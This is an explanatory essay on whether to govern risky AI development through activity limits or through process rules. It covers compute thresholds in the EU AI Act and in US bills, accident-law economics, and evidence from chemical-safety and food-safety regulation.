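# Limiting Risky AI Activities or Regulating How They Are Done: Two Approaches Compared

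## What separates a limit on an activity from a rule about how to carry it out?

Governments have two broad ways of reducing the risk from a dangerous activity. They can restrict the activity itself, by banning it or capping how much of it anyone does, or they can allow it and require procedures such as hazard studies, written plans, tests, record-keeping and inspections. Industrial safety law has used both for decades, on chemicals, food, asbestos, offshore oil and radiation. Governments now face the same choice with AI. The European Union already prescribes procedures for the developers of the largest AI models, and in September 2026 members of the United States Congress introduced a bill that would stop some AI development outright.

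A limit on an activity and a rule about how to carry it out can apply to almost the same AI models. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a developer whose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to assess and reduce the risks that the model poses. The developer may then train a model ten times as large. The American bill, H.R. 10538, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", roughly AI that outperforms people in most fields, and would pause work on a wider class of advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. That wider class generally begins at 10^25 operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, so a company working on a model just over that threshold would have to stop.

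### What the number counts

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer trains such a model by running an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and correcting the weights a little at each step. The three technical inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe training as the part of development that uses the most compute. The developer designs the model, trains it, enhances it through methods such as fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), and then deploys it, or puts it to use.

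Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making the model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the network processes during training. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens, the total is just over 10^25 operations. A single data-centre chip doing 10^15 operations a second, the right order of magnitude for current hardware, would need more than 300 years to do that many, while ten thousand of them at full speed would need about twelve days.

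Lawmakers use compute because it is practical to monitor and control. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips more easily than anyone can restrict data or algorithms, which can be copied. Operations are also easy to count, and a few firms dominate chipmaking. Sastry and colleagues give these reasons for governing AI through compute, but concede that compute alone does not determine what a model can do.

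### The test

A limit forbids an activity, or caps its amount, scale or speed, however carefully anyone carries it out. A process rule allows the activity but requires certain planning, testing, documentation or oversight. A rule is a limit if a firm that followed every required procedure perfectly still could not do as much of the activity as it liked.

A law's wording is a poor guide to whether it limits an activity or regulates how the activity is carried out. S. 2938, a bill before the U.S. Senate, contains a section headed "Prohibition on deployment", with fines of at least $1 million a day. The section prohibits deploying an advanced AI system while out of compliance with the bill's other duties, which include giving the government detailed information about how the developer trained and built the system. It is part of a process rule, because a developer that complies may deploy as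 many systems as it wants.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act is also a process rule, although its purpose is to reduce firms' use of toxic chemicals. It requires firms that use large quantities of these chemicals to study how the chemicals move through their plants and write a plan for using less. The firms do not have to follow the plan, so a factory could comply with the law and still use more solvent every year.

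The test has some weaknesses. Procedures cost money, and a firm may do less of an activity because of the added expense, so "as much as it likes" has to mean as much as it likes at the new price. A procedure may also be impossible to complete. For example, a law that let anyone run a reactor after proving that it would never leak would be a process rule in form, but it would work as a ban until somebody found such a proof.

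Whether a rule limits an activity also depends on how the activity is defined. A motorway speed limit restricts driving fast but not driving itself, since motorists can still drive as many miles as they like. AI involves several activities, so anyone who calls a rule a limit on "AI" needs to specify which of them it stops. The pause in H.R. 10538 would stop anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying an unreleased one. The prohibition in S. 2938 applies only to deployment.

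### Three points at which a rule can act

Scholars of regulation usually sort rules differently, by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. The standard scheme, from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), divides that work into planning, acting, and producing outputs. The outputs include goods for sale and side effects such as pollution or injured workers.

A technology standard applies at the acting stage and names the equipment to install or the steps to take. A performance standard applies at the output stage, setting a result and leaving the means to the firm. For example, a regulator may limit workers' exposure to a chemical and let the employer choose between better ventilation and a different chemical. Management-based regulation, the purest form of process rule, applies at the planning stage. It requires firms to analyse their own hazards, write a plan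 for dealing with them and, usually, carry it out.

Since 1996, for example, the Department of Agriculture has required American meat and poultry plants to use a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). The plant draws a flow chart of its production and marks the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point it sets a value that the process has to meet, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. It keeps records of all this for inspectors. The plant chooses the values itself and does not need advance approval for the plan. People in food safety call these values "critical limits", which is confusing here because they govern the condition of the food and don't cap how much the plant produces.

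None of the three kinds of rule determines whether there should be a meat plant at all or how much meat it may process. Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of a regulation as given and ask which instrument will achieve it at the least cost, and their scheme is best read as taking the activity as given too. Limiting the activity is a separate choice, and a government can use a limit alone or with any of the three kinds of rule.

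One passage in Coglianese and Lazer's article counts against this reading, because it groups a tradable industry-wide quota with performance standards. But that quota applies to a harmful output. A factory under an emissions quota can double its production if it halves the emissions from each unit, so taking more care still lets it produce more. The difference disappears when the inputs determine the harm. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, which a regulator can calculate from inputs without measuring anything at the chimney. For a coal plant that cannot capture its carbon dioxide, a cap on emissions is a cap on burning coal. A performance standard therefore works as a rule about how to do something only as long as firms have some cleaner way of doing it.

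### The forms that each approach takes

Limits and process rules both come in several forms, all of them familiar from ordinary industry.

| Form | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban (limit) | Forbids the activity altogether | A law against selling asbestos insulation |
| Cap (limit) | Sets a ceiling for each person, firm or site | The most hours a lorry driver may drive in a day |
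| Quota (limit) | Fixes a total and shares it out | The tonnes of cod that each boat may land in a season |
| Moratorium (limit) | Stops the activity for a time or until something happens | A halt to new drilling while investigators study a blowout |
| Speed limit (limit) | Restricts the rate | The most birds per minute on a poultry slaughter line |
| Hazard analysis (process) | Makes the firm study what could go wrong | A chemical plant's review of each process that uses listed substances |
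| Plan (process) | Makes the firm write down how it will control the hazard | A Massachusetts factory's plan for using fewer toxic chemicals |
| Audit (process) | Makes someone check practice against the rules | The compliance audit that US chemical-safety rules call for every three years |
| Incident report (process) | Makes the firm tell the regulator when something goes wrong | An employer's report of a worker's death |

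A poultry plant can be subject to both a HACCP food-safety plan and a line-speed limit. Better hygiene improves the plant's record under the plan but doesn't change how many birds it may process per minute.

American proposals on AI have taken several of these forms. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who also sponsors the Senate version of the superintelligence ban, introduced a bill to pause the building of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would limit AI indirectly, by restricting construction of the buildings that house the chips. A bipartisan House draft would instead require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This reporting duty would not limit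 what developers can build.

### Licences

Licences are harder to classify because the word covers both approaches. A driving licence is a process rule, since anyone of age who passes the test can get one and the authority sets no limit on the number of drivers. A city that issues only a thousand taxi licences has capped the number of taxis, and it will refuse further applicants however well they drive.

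A licensing scheme limits an activity if the authority can refuse applicants who meet every requirement, either because there are already enough operators or because it judges that no precaution would make the particular activity acceptable. If the authority can refuse only applicants who fail the requirements, the scheme is a rule about how to carry out the activity.

After its pause, the superintelligence bill would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to get a charter from the new department, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Each advanced model would also need approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The charter would be a process rule, though perhaps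 an expensive one, if the department had to grant it to every company that met its published rules. If the department could refuse a company that met them all, the charter would be a limit that the department could tighten or loosen at will. The bill offers no licence for superintelligence itself on any terms. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill's lead House sponsor, the department would supervise the destruction of any such system.

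### Triggers and caps

The EU AI Act and the American bill H.R. 10538 use the number 10^25 differently. In the Act, it is a trigger threshold above which extra duties apply. In the bill, it is a cap while the pause lasts, and work on any system above it has to stop.

Trigger thresholds are common and long established. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration lists dangerous chemicals, and a firm that uses more than a specified amount of one must carry out hazard analyses and write operating procedures. It can hold ten times that amount if it meets these requirements. Such thresholds exempt small users, for whom the burden of the duties would outweigh the benefit. S. 2938 also has one, at 10^26 operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

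If crossing a threshold triggers extra duties, a firm will cross it whenever it expects to gain more than those duties cost. Some firms will stay just below to save themselves the trouble, so a trigger does hold back a little activity around the threshold, but the firms with the most to gain will pay the cost and carry on. If the threshold is a cap, a law-abiding firm will stay below it however much it could gain by crossing. This appeals to people who think the gains are tempting companies into something too dangerous to do at all. It also means that a cap in the wrong place costs more than a trigger in the wrong place, because the firm loses the gain itself rather than just the cost of the extra duties.

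Both laws apply their threshold to each model separately. A company could train twenty models at 9 × 10^24 operations each, using eighteen times the threshold in total, without any single model exceeding it. The cap in H.R. 10538 therefore limits the size of a training run but not the number of runs. The head of the new department would also adjust the cap every year.

Once the department had its staff and rules, the pause would end and the charter requirement would begin for the same class of systems. The figure would then change from a cap to a trigger, the point above which a company needs permission.

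## When does economic theory favour a limit, a process, or both?

The case for limiting an activity depends mainly on how much harm it would still do if everyone were careful. This idea comes from the economics of accident law. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates two decisions people make about a dangerous activity. The care level is how much precaution they take each time, such as how slowly they drive. The activity level is how much of the activity they do, such as how many miles they drive. Careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians, so the number of accidents depends on miles as well as speed.

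A process rule regulates the care level, and a limit the activity level. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains when everyone takes all the required precautions. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of $400 million in damage counts as $4 million.

### Why a careful firm does too much

Shavell compared two rules for when an injurer must compensate a victim. Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, whereas under the negligence rule they pay only if they took less than "due care", a standard that a court sets. A process rule is more like the negligence rule, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing further, however much harm it causes.

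His model uses x for the care level and y for the activity level. The expected harm from each unit of activity is l(x), which falls as care increases, though by less and less. The injurer's own benefit, after paying for the care, is a(x, y). Society's net gain is then

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm, y × l(x), so the choice that is best for the injurer is also best for society. Under the negligence rule, an injurer who has taken due care pays nothing for the harm and so picks the activity level that maximizes a(x, y).

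Shavell suggests a simple form for a(x, y), which is the benefit of the activity, z(y), minus the cost of care, v(x) × y. The injurer expands until the benefit of one more unit, z′(y), has fallen to the cost of taking care over it:

z′(y) = v(x)

Society would be better off if the injurer stopped sooner, at

z′(y) = v(x) + l(x)

The difference between the two is l(x), the residual risk of one more unit. Because the injurer does not pay for this expected harm, they carry out units of the activity that are worth more than the cost of care but less than the cost of care and harm together. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) adds that this excess matters more when the residual risk is larger.

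The same thing happens through prices when the injurer is a business. If careful taxi firms don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, competition brings fares down to the cost of running the taxis. Fares are then too low, so passengers take too many trips.

The argument for a limit is strongest when the victims are strangers to the business, like the neighbours of a chemical plant, or customers who don't know what they are exposed to. Shavell gives the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know the risk, they take it into account and eat out less often, so careful restaurants serve the right number of meals without a limit. If diners underestimate the risk, they eat out too much.

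### Five projects

An invented example shows how the two kinds of rule combine. A firm has five possible projects, which would bring it benefits of $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. Each project would cause strangers $9 million in expected harm, or $4 million if the firm spent $1 million on precautions. The firm pays for none of the harm.

| Rule | Projects done | Benefits | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net value |
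|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 30 | 0 | 45 | −15 |
| Care required | 5 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Cap of three, no care | 3 | 24 | 0 | 27 | −3 |
| Cap of three, care required | 3 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

Requiring care raises the total by 20. The firm still does all five projects, since even the last one brings in 2 and costs the firm only 1. But each project costs society 5, counting the care and the remaining harm, and the last two bring in only 4 and 2. Stopping those two raises the total by another 4.

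The cap does badly on its own. Without precautions, only the first project is worth doing, so the best cap allows one project, with a net value of 1. If the government could have only one rule in this case, it should require care.

The best policy depends on how much harm remains after precautions. Suppose the precautions cut the harm from 9 to 0.5 instead of 4. All five projects are now worth doing, for a total of 22.5, and a cap of three would reduce the total to 19.5. Or suppose each project does harm of 25 without precautions and 20 with them. Spending 1 on precautions still prevents 5 of harm, as it did at first. But even the best project brings in 10 and costs society 21, so the best cap is zero. Requiring care without a cap would leave society 75 worse off than if the firm did nothing.

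The example assumes that the firm receives all the benefits. Firms often benefit other people too, and they ignore those benefits just as they ignore the harm. If outsiders gained 3 from each project in the original example, requiring care alone would produce a total of 20, and adding the cap of three would lower it to 18. Anyone who uses residual risk to argue for a limit has to show that the harm firms ignore is greater than the benefit they ignore.

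### What the regulator has to know

A regulator needs much less information to require care than to set the right cap. In the example, it can require the precautions if it knows that spending 1 prevents 5 of harm, but to set the cap at three it also has to know what the projects are worth to the firm. Shavell says this is probably why courts judge how carefully people drive but not how much. To judge how much, a court would have to decide how many miles someone ought to drive, and it might struggle even to find out how many they had driven.

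One way round this is to require more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. Shavell shows that if a court can control only care, the best standard is usually higher than the efficient level, partly because the added expense discourages the activity. In the original example, suppose stricter precautions would cost 2.5 per project and reduce the harm to 3. They would cost 1.5 more than the basic precautions but reduce harm by only 1 more, which is wasteful on any single project. But the firm would drop the project worth 2, and the total would rise from 5 to 6. That is still less than the 9 achieved by combining the cap with the basic precautions.

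Shavell also points out that the problem extends beyond the activity level. Firms will neglect any way of reducing risk that the standard leaves out, such as research into safer technology. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. If the firm had to pay for every crane accident, it might buy a safer crane. Under the negligence rule, it might keep the old one because it knows that a victim would struggle to prove in court that the firm needed a new one.

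American law already uses residual risk to decide when a standard of care is not enough. According to Shavell, courts impose strict liability on activities that carry a "highly significant risk of physical harm even when reasonable care is exercised", if the activity is also uncommon. Blasting is the standard example. He thinks the requirement that the activity be uncommon is a mistake, since it exempts dangerous activities such as hunting and piping natural gas merely because they are widespread.

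### Firms that do too little

Gilo and Guttel (2009) argue in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* that a duty of care can also make firms produce less than they should. Courts applying the negligence rule require a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. If the harm grows with output but the cost of the precaution is fixed, a firm may be able to avoid this requirement by staying small.

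In Gilo and Guttel's example, a factory can eliminate its pollution by raising its smokestack, which costs $120 however much the factory produces. At low output, the factory makes a profit of $1,000 and does $110 of harm to its neighbours. A court would not require the smokestack, because it costs more than the harm it would prevent. At high output, the profit is $1,100 and the harm is $130, so a court would require it. The factory stays small, because expanding and paying for the smokestack would reduce its profit to $980. Expanding would be better for society, since it would yield $980 with no pollution, while staying small yields $890 after subtracting the harm.

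A cap at the low output would lock in the worse result. Requiring the taller smokestack at every level of output would solve the problem, because the factory would then make $880 by staying small and $980 by expanding. Gilo and Guttel propose something similar. According to *Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, a response to their article, they would impose liability for omitting precautions, even ones that are not worth their cost, whenever the threat of liability removes the incentive to stay small.

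The factory stays small only because expanding would bring in $100, less than the $120 the smokestack costs. If expanding brought in $500, the factory would build the smokestack and grow. The incentive to stay small also disappears when precautions cost the same for each unit, as in the five-project example. The same incentive keeps some firms just below a trigger threshold.

### Charging for the activity or fixing its amount

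Shavell notes that a negligence rule combined with a tax on the activity could also produce the right result, without limiting the firm to three projects. In the example, if each project carried a charge of 4, the firm would choose to drop the last two, since a project would have to bring in more than 5 to cover both the charge and the cost of care. A government that knew all the figures could get the same outcome with either the charge or the cap.

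The two have different effects when the government is unsure of the figures. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), imagined a regulator who wants firms to produce some amount q of a good thing, such as clean air, but doesn't know exactly what it will cost them. The regulator can set a price and let firms choose the quantity, or fix the quantity and let the cost turn out as it may. It then has to live with the choice for a while. He calculated the expected advantage of the price over the quantity as

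Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ 2C″²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of one more unit. C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms produce more, and B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, which is negative because the benefit falls. If σ² is 4, C″ is 1 and B″ is −0.5, then Δ is 1 and setting a price is better. If B″ is −3 and the other values stay the same, Δ is −4 and fixing the quantity is better. In general, fixing the quantity is better when the benefit curves more sharply than the cost.

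For a dangerous activity, the benefit of a firm holding back is the harm people avoid, and the cost is the profit the firm gives up. The benefit curves sharply if harm rises steeply past some point. Weitzman's example is a river that pollution has made just unfit for swimming, where a little more or less pollution matters far more than in one that is already filthy or still very clean.

Suppose the government has underestimated the benefits of the five projects, which are really 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4. With a charge of 4 and care required, the firm now does four projects instead of three. If every project does harm of 4, the fourth is worth 1 to society, which would be lost under a cap of three. But suppose the first three projects do harm of 4 each and the fourth does harm of 50, because it pushes the river past the point at which the fish die. The charge then leaves society 45 worse off than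 the cap would have, because it allows the fourth project.

Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004) show that a tax is best when the damage from pollution is proportional to its amount, and that a quota is best when there is a critical level beyond which the damage grows without bound. Between these extremes, Weitzman thought that planners would often prefer to set quantities because doing so is "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes". Under his formula, prices have a large advantage only in a narrow set of circumstances but can be disastrous in many.

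Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally, unless harm and profit rise together. If an activity is most profitable when it is most dangerous, a firm facing a fixed charge will do more of it at the worst time, which strengthens the case for fixing the quantity. Having many firms with different and independent costs strengthens the case for a price, because a price leads the firms that can cut back at the lowest cost to do most of the cutting, which a regulator assigning quantities could not easily arrange.

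Weitzman did not discuss process rules, but a process rule works rather like a price, because the firm pays for the required precautions and then does as much as it likes. Nobody sets that price to match the remaining risk. In the example, the firm pays 1 per project for care, and harm of 4 remains. So if harm rises steeply, a process rule has the same weakness as a charge, and the implied charge is also likely to be too low.

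A cap has this advantage only if it applies to whatever causes the harm. If the regulator caps the number of chimneys and firms build bigger ones, the pollution is still uncertain and the river may still pass the critical point.

### When to let firms write their own precautions

So far we have assumed that "care" is a single item that costs 1 and that the government knows what it is. Often the government does not know which precautions work. Coglianese and Lazer address this problem in their conditions for management-based regulation, in which firms study their own hazards and write their own plans.

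Their first condition is that the results are hard to measure. If an inspector can measure the pollution leaving a factory, a performance standard is enough. Meat is harder to check because it sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results come back. Serious chemical accidents are so rare that a plant with no accidents may be safe or just lucky.

The second condition is that firms differ from one another or change quickly. If they all use the same stable technology, the government can find a good precaution and require it everywhere. When Coglianese and Lazer were writing, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's chemical-safety rules covered more than 25,000 sites, from oil refineries to sewage works, and no single list of equipment would have suited them all. Regulating AI developers is similarly difficult because their methods change from one model to the next.

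When both conditions hold, the firm knows much more about its hazards than the government does, so it makes sense to have the firm do the analysis. But the firm may not act on that analysis. Coglianese and Lazer treat the firm's choice as having two stages. The firm first decides whether to make a plan, weighing the cost of planning against the expected gains and the penalty for not planning. Once it has a plan, it knows what the plan would cost or save, and it decides whether to carry it out.

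| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

They think the last case is probably the most common. If the regulator can check only the planning, they write, firms "cannot be expected to implement costly plans". A firm whose plan would cost $500,000 to implement will do so only if the expected penalty for not implementing it is larger. If the regulator has a 1 in 10 chance of noticing, the fine must exceed $5 million.

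Enforcing firms' plans without requiring firms to plan can discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that has a 10% chance of discovering, through planning, a way to save $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to this firm, so it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 even before paying for the planning, so it is better off not planning.

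Firms that have to plan have a reason to leave out hazards that are expensive to fix and that an inspector would be unlikely to find. This is a problem because the government asks firms to analyse their own hazards in order to find the ones inspectors would miss.

Weak enforcement also affects how much of an activity a government should allow. Suppose the firm in the original example takes its precautions on only half its projects. Each project then costs society 7 on average, instead of 5, and the best cap falls from three projects to two. A government that cannot check whether firms take precautions therefore has a reason to set a lower cap than one that can.

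### Harm that nobody can pay for or undo

In Shavell's model, strict liability would make a limit unnecessary, since injurers who pay for all the harm they cause choose the right activity level themselves. This works only if they can pay. Shavell (2005), a later article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, explains that people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause will engage in the activity too often and take too little care.

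In the five-project example, suppose an accident does harm of 400 and the firm has only 50. With precautions, each project has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, so the expected harm is 4. But the firm can lose at most 50, so it expects to pay only 0.5. Without precautions, the chance is 2.25 in 100 and the firm expects to pay 1.125. Spending 1 on precautions would save it only 0.625, so it does all five projects without them. The net value is −15, the same as with no rule at all.

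Insurance helps less than one might expect, because people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have less reason to buy it. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) describes someone who buys $100,000 of liability cover but would escape $70,000 of that liability if uninsured. Since 70% of his premium covers liability he would never have had to pay, he may reasonably buy less cover or none. Governments can make insurance compulsory, or allow only firms with a minimum amount of assets to carry out the activity. Shavell (2004) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that a minimum asset requirement may be better when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, because compulsory insurance then weakens the incentive to be careful. If the possible harm is larger than any firm or insurer could cover, requiring firms to be able to pay for it in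 full amounts to a ban.

Process rules, caps and charges paid in advance don't have this problem, because they apply before anything goes wrong. The larger the possible harm relative to the firm's assets, the more the government has to rely on them.

Irreversible harm creates a further difficulty. In a footnote to his 1980 article, Shavell says one of his results favouring strict liability holds only for losses that money can compensate, and gives death from food poisoning as an exception. Payment does not restore the dead, and it compensates no one if everyone who might have received it is also dead.

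Irreversibility also affects how a government can correct its mistakes. In Weitzman's model, a bad choice stays in force until the regulator can revise the rule. If a cap is too low, people lose some benefits until the government raises it, but if a rule is too permissive and the harm is permanent, tightening it later does not undo the harm. This favours starting with a low cap and raising it. The argument is weaker if delay also does permanent harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug.

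Irreversibility alone does not justify a ban. If a permanent harm is small or unlikely enough, the residual risk may be only 0.5, and the cap in the example then destroys value. But when the harm is large, the probabilities become very hard to establish. Suppose an accident would do harm of 1 million in the units of the example, or $1 trillion. A residual risk of 0.5 per project then means a 1 in 2 million chance of an accident, and a residual risk of 20 means 1 in 50,000. The firm should do all five projects in the first case and none in the second, but it could not tell which case it was in even after thousands of projects without an accident.

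## How have process rules worked in industrial safety?

Process rules have probably made chemical plants and food somewhat safer, but few studies have tested them well. Some firms have written long safety documents that missed the hazard that later killed people. How well the rules work depends largely on who reads a firm's plan and what they can do about a bad one.

### The 1992 chemical-safety standard

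The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its Process Safety Management standard in 1992, eight years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. The standard applies starting at 100 pounds of phosgene, 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of pure ammonia, according to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online copy of the rule.

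A plant with 20,000 pounds of ammonia first has to collect written information about the chemical and the equipment, including pipe diagrams, the safe range of temperatures and pressures, and the most ammonia it intends to hold. The plant sets that maximum itself.

The next step is the hazard analysis, in which a team that includes at least one employee with experience of that particular process works out what could go wrong. The team can choose among several methods. In one, the hazard and operability study, it goes through the plant's diagrams one section at a time and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, flow in the wrong direction, and so on. For a pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor, the team might find that a pump failure would stop the flow and cause the reactor to overheat within minutes. If the only safeguard is an alarm that operators often ignore, the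 team might recommend a second pump.

The employer must deal with each recommendation promptly and record its decision. OSHA lets employers reject a recommendation if they document a good reason. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

The plant then writes operating procedures for starting up, running normally and shutting down in an emergency, and certifies every year that they are current. It trains workers before they operate the process and again at least every three years. Before changing a chemical, equipment or a procedure, it must consider how the change would affect safety, unless it is only replacing a part with an equivalent one. Without this step, the hazard analysis would soon be out of date.

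The employer must start an investigation within 48 hours of a catastrophic release or a near miss. Including near misses gives the plant more to learn from, since it may never have a real catastrophe. Every three years, the employer must also audit its own compliance. At least one auditor must know the process, but none has to come from outside the firm.

No one in government has to approve any of this. The plant keeps the documents, and OSHA may see them if it inspects.

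Coglianese and Lazer report wide agreement that the chemical-accident rules improved safety practices, and that both industry and unions supported them. They also cite an analysis in which damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the rules were not introduced until 1992, and plants then had until May 1994 to complete a quarter of their hazard analyses and until May 1997 to complete all of them. Most of the fall may therefore have had other causes.

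### The accidental-release rule

OSHA's standard is meant mainly to protect workers. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted accident-prevention rules to protect people outside the facilities, as part of its Risk Management Program. The EPA based the requirements for the program's strictest tier on OSHA's, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), a legal briefing on the program's history.

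The program adds an analysis of what a release could do beyond the site and a plan for responding to one. The plant must put its results into a risk management plan, send the plan to the agency, and revise it every five years, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. The public can see some of this information, so neighbours can put pressure on a plant even when the regulator does not. In 1999, however, Congress restricted access to the part about off-site consequences.

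The rest of the program's history shows that a process rule can easily change before anyone has tried it. In 2017 the Obama administration added several duties. Some plants would have had to hire outside auditors instead of auditing themselves, and some to study whether they could switch to safer technology. The first Trump administration repealed most of these duties in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded them in 2024. In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed removing most of them again.

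The main duties from 2017 would have applied from 2021 or 2022, and those from 2024 will apply from May 2027, according to Mondaq. The EPA has therefore adopted a general duty to use outside auditors twice, and no plant has yet had to comply with it. (Some plants have had outside audits as part of settlements with the agency.)

EPA's new proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would either drop the duty to conduct these audits or keep it for ten years, and only for plants with two reportable accidents within five years, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The 2024 rule also requires many refineries and chemical plants to study safer technology, and some of them to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. The proposal would require the study only for new processes, because EPA argues that a firm can best consider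 alternatives while it is still designing the plant.

OMB, the White House budget office, says the proposal aims in part to remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents. That test is hard to meet for requirements that have never been in force. EPA figures show that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). This drop came before the 2024 additions could have had any effect, so accidents can evidently fall without the additions, though they might fall further with them.

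The EPA estimates that its proposal would save firms about $240 million a year. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* puts the number of plants at more than 11,000, so the average saving would be a little over $21,000 per plant. The environmental group Earthjustice counts 90 deaths and more than 19,000 injuries from incidents at such plants between 2004 and 2020. Nobody has measured how many of those injuries the 2024 duties would have prevented, which one would need to know to weigh the savings against the harm.

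Opponents of the proposal also cite the 2013 explosion at a fertiliser facility in the town of West, Texas, which killed 15 people. Stricter duties for listed chemicals would not have covered the fertiliser that exploded, ammonium nitrate, because it is on neither OSHA's list nor the EPA's. A process rule that applies only to listed hazards can miss others, however thorough its procedures are.

The EPA stopped taking comments on the proposal on 11 May 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2024 duties remain due in May 2027 unless the final rule changes them.

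### Food-safety plans

HACCP, the American food-safety system described earlier, has better outcome data than the chemical rules because inspectors can test meat for bacteria. The Department of Agriculture sampled meat before and after plants adopted HACCP and found that the prevalence of *Salmonella* had fallen by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. National surveillance data also showed that the combined incidence of seven kinds of bacterial food poisoning fell 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer report both results.

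They warn that these figures do not control for anything else that changed over the same years. Suppose that 20% of chickens carried *Salmonella* before the rule and 12% carried it four years later. If colder storage and stricter supermarket buyers would have brought the figure down to 15% anyway, the rule accounts for only three percentage points of the eight-point drop. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need data from similar plants that did not have to follow it.

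Even if the new regulations caused the whole fall, the HACCP plans may not account for all of it. The department introduced performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* at the same time, so plants had to meet measured targets as well as write plans, and some may have cleaned up because of the tests. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's powers, partly because it counted bacteria already on the meat when it arrived at the plant.

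The plans were often poor. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. These 47 were slightly less than 1% of the plants it inspected, and if it chose plants it already had doubts about, the result overstates how common the problems were.

An incomplete hazard analysis is a serious failure because every later step depends on it. If a plant overlooks the bacteria that grow when a cooling line stops, it won't mark that line as a control point, set a temperature for it, or write down what to do when the temperature is wrong. The meat could then spoil even if staff followed the plan perfectly and kept complete records.

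Even bad plans may have helped. A plan that covers six hazards out of eight may improve the control of those six, and a firm that had never studied its production line may have found some easy improvements. We can't tell from the figures how much of the fall in *Salmonella* was due to such plans.

### A plan that firms need not follow

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires less than either the chemical rules or HACCP, because firms must write plans but don't have to carry them out. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the public cannot read it, so neighbours cannot press the firm to follow it.

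Massachusetts reported that its firms used 41% less of the toxic chemicals in 1999 than in 1990 and that toxic emissions had fallen by 87%, and it credited the Act with at least part of these reductions. Emissions fell by more than the national average. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also did better than average, without any comparable law.

The economist Lori Bennear made a more careful comparison in a 2007 article, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* Fourteen states had adopted planning laws of this general kind. She used a national register of toxic releases to follow about 31,000 manufacturing plants, and compared changes in releases in those states with changes elsewhere. Releases fell by about 30% more where firms had to plan. The difference lasted for about six years and then faded.

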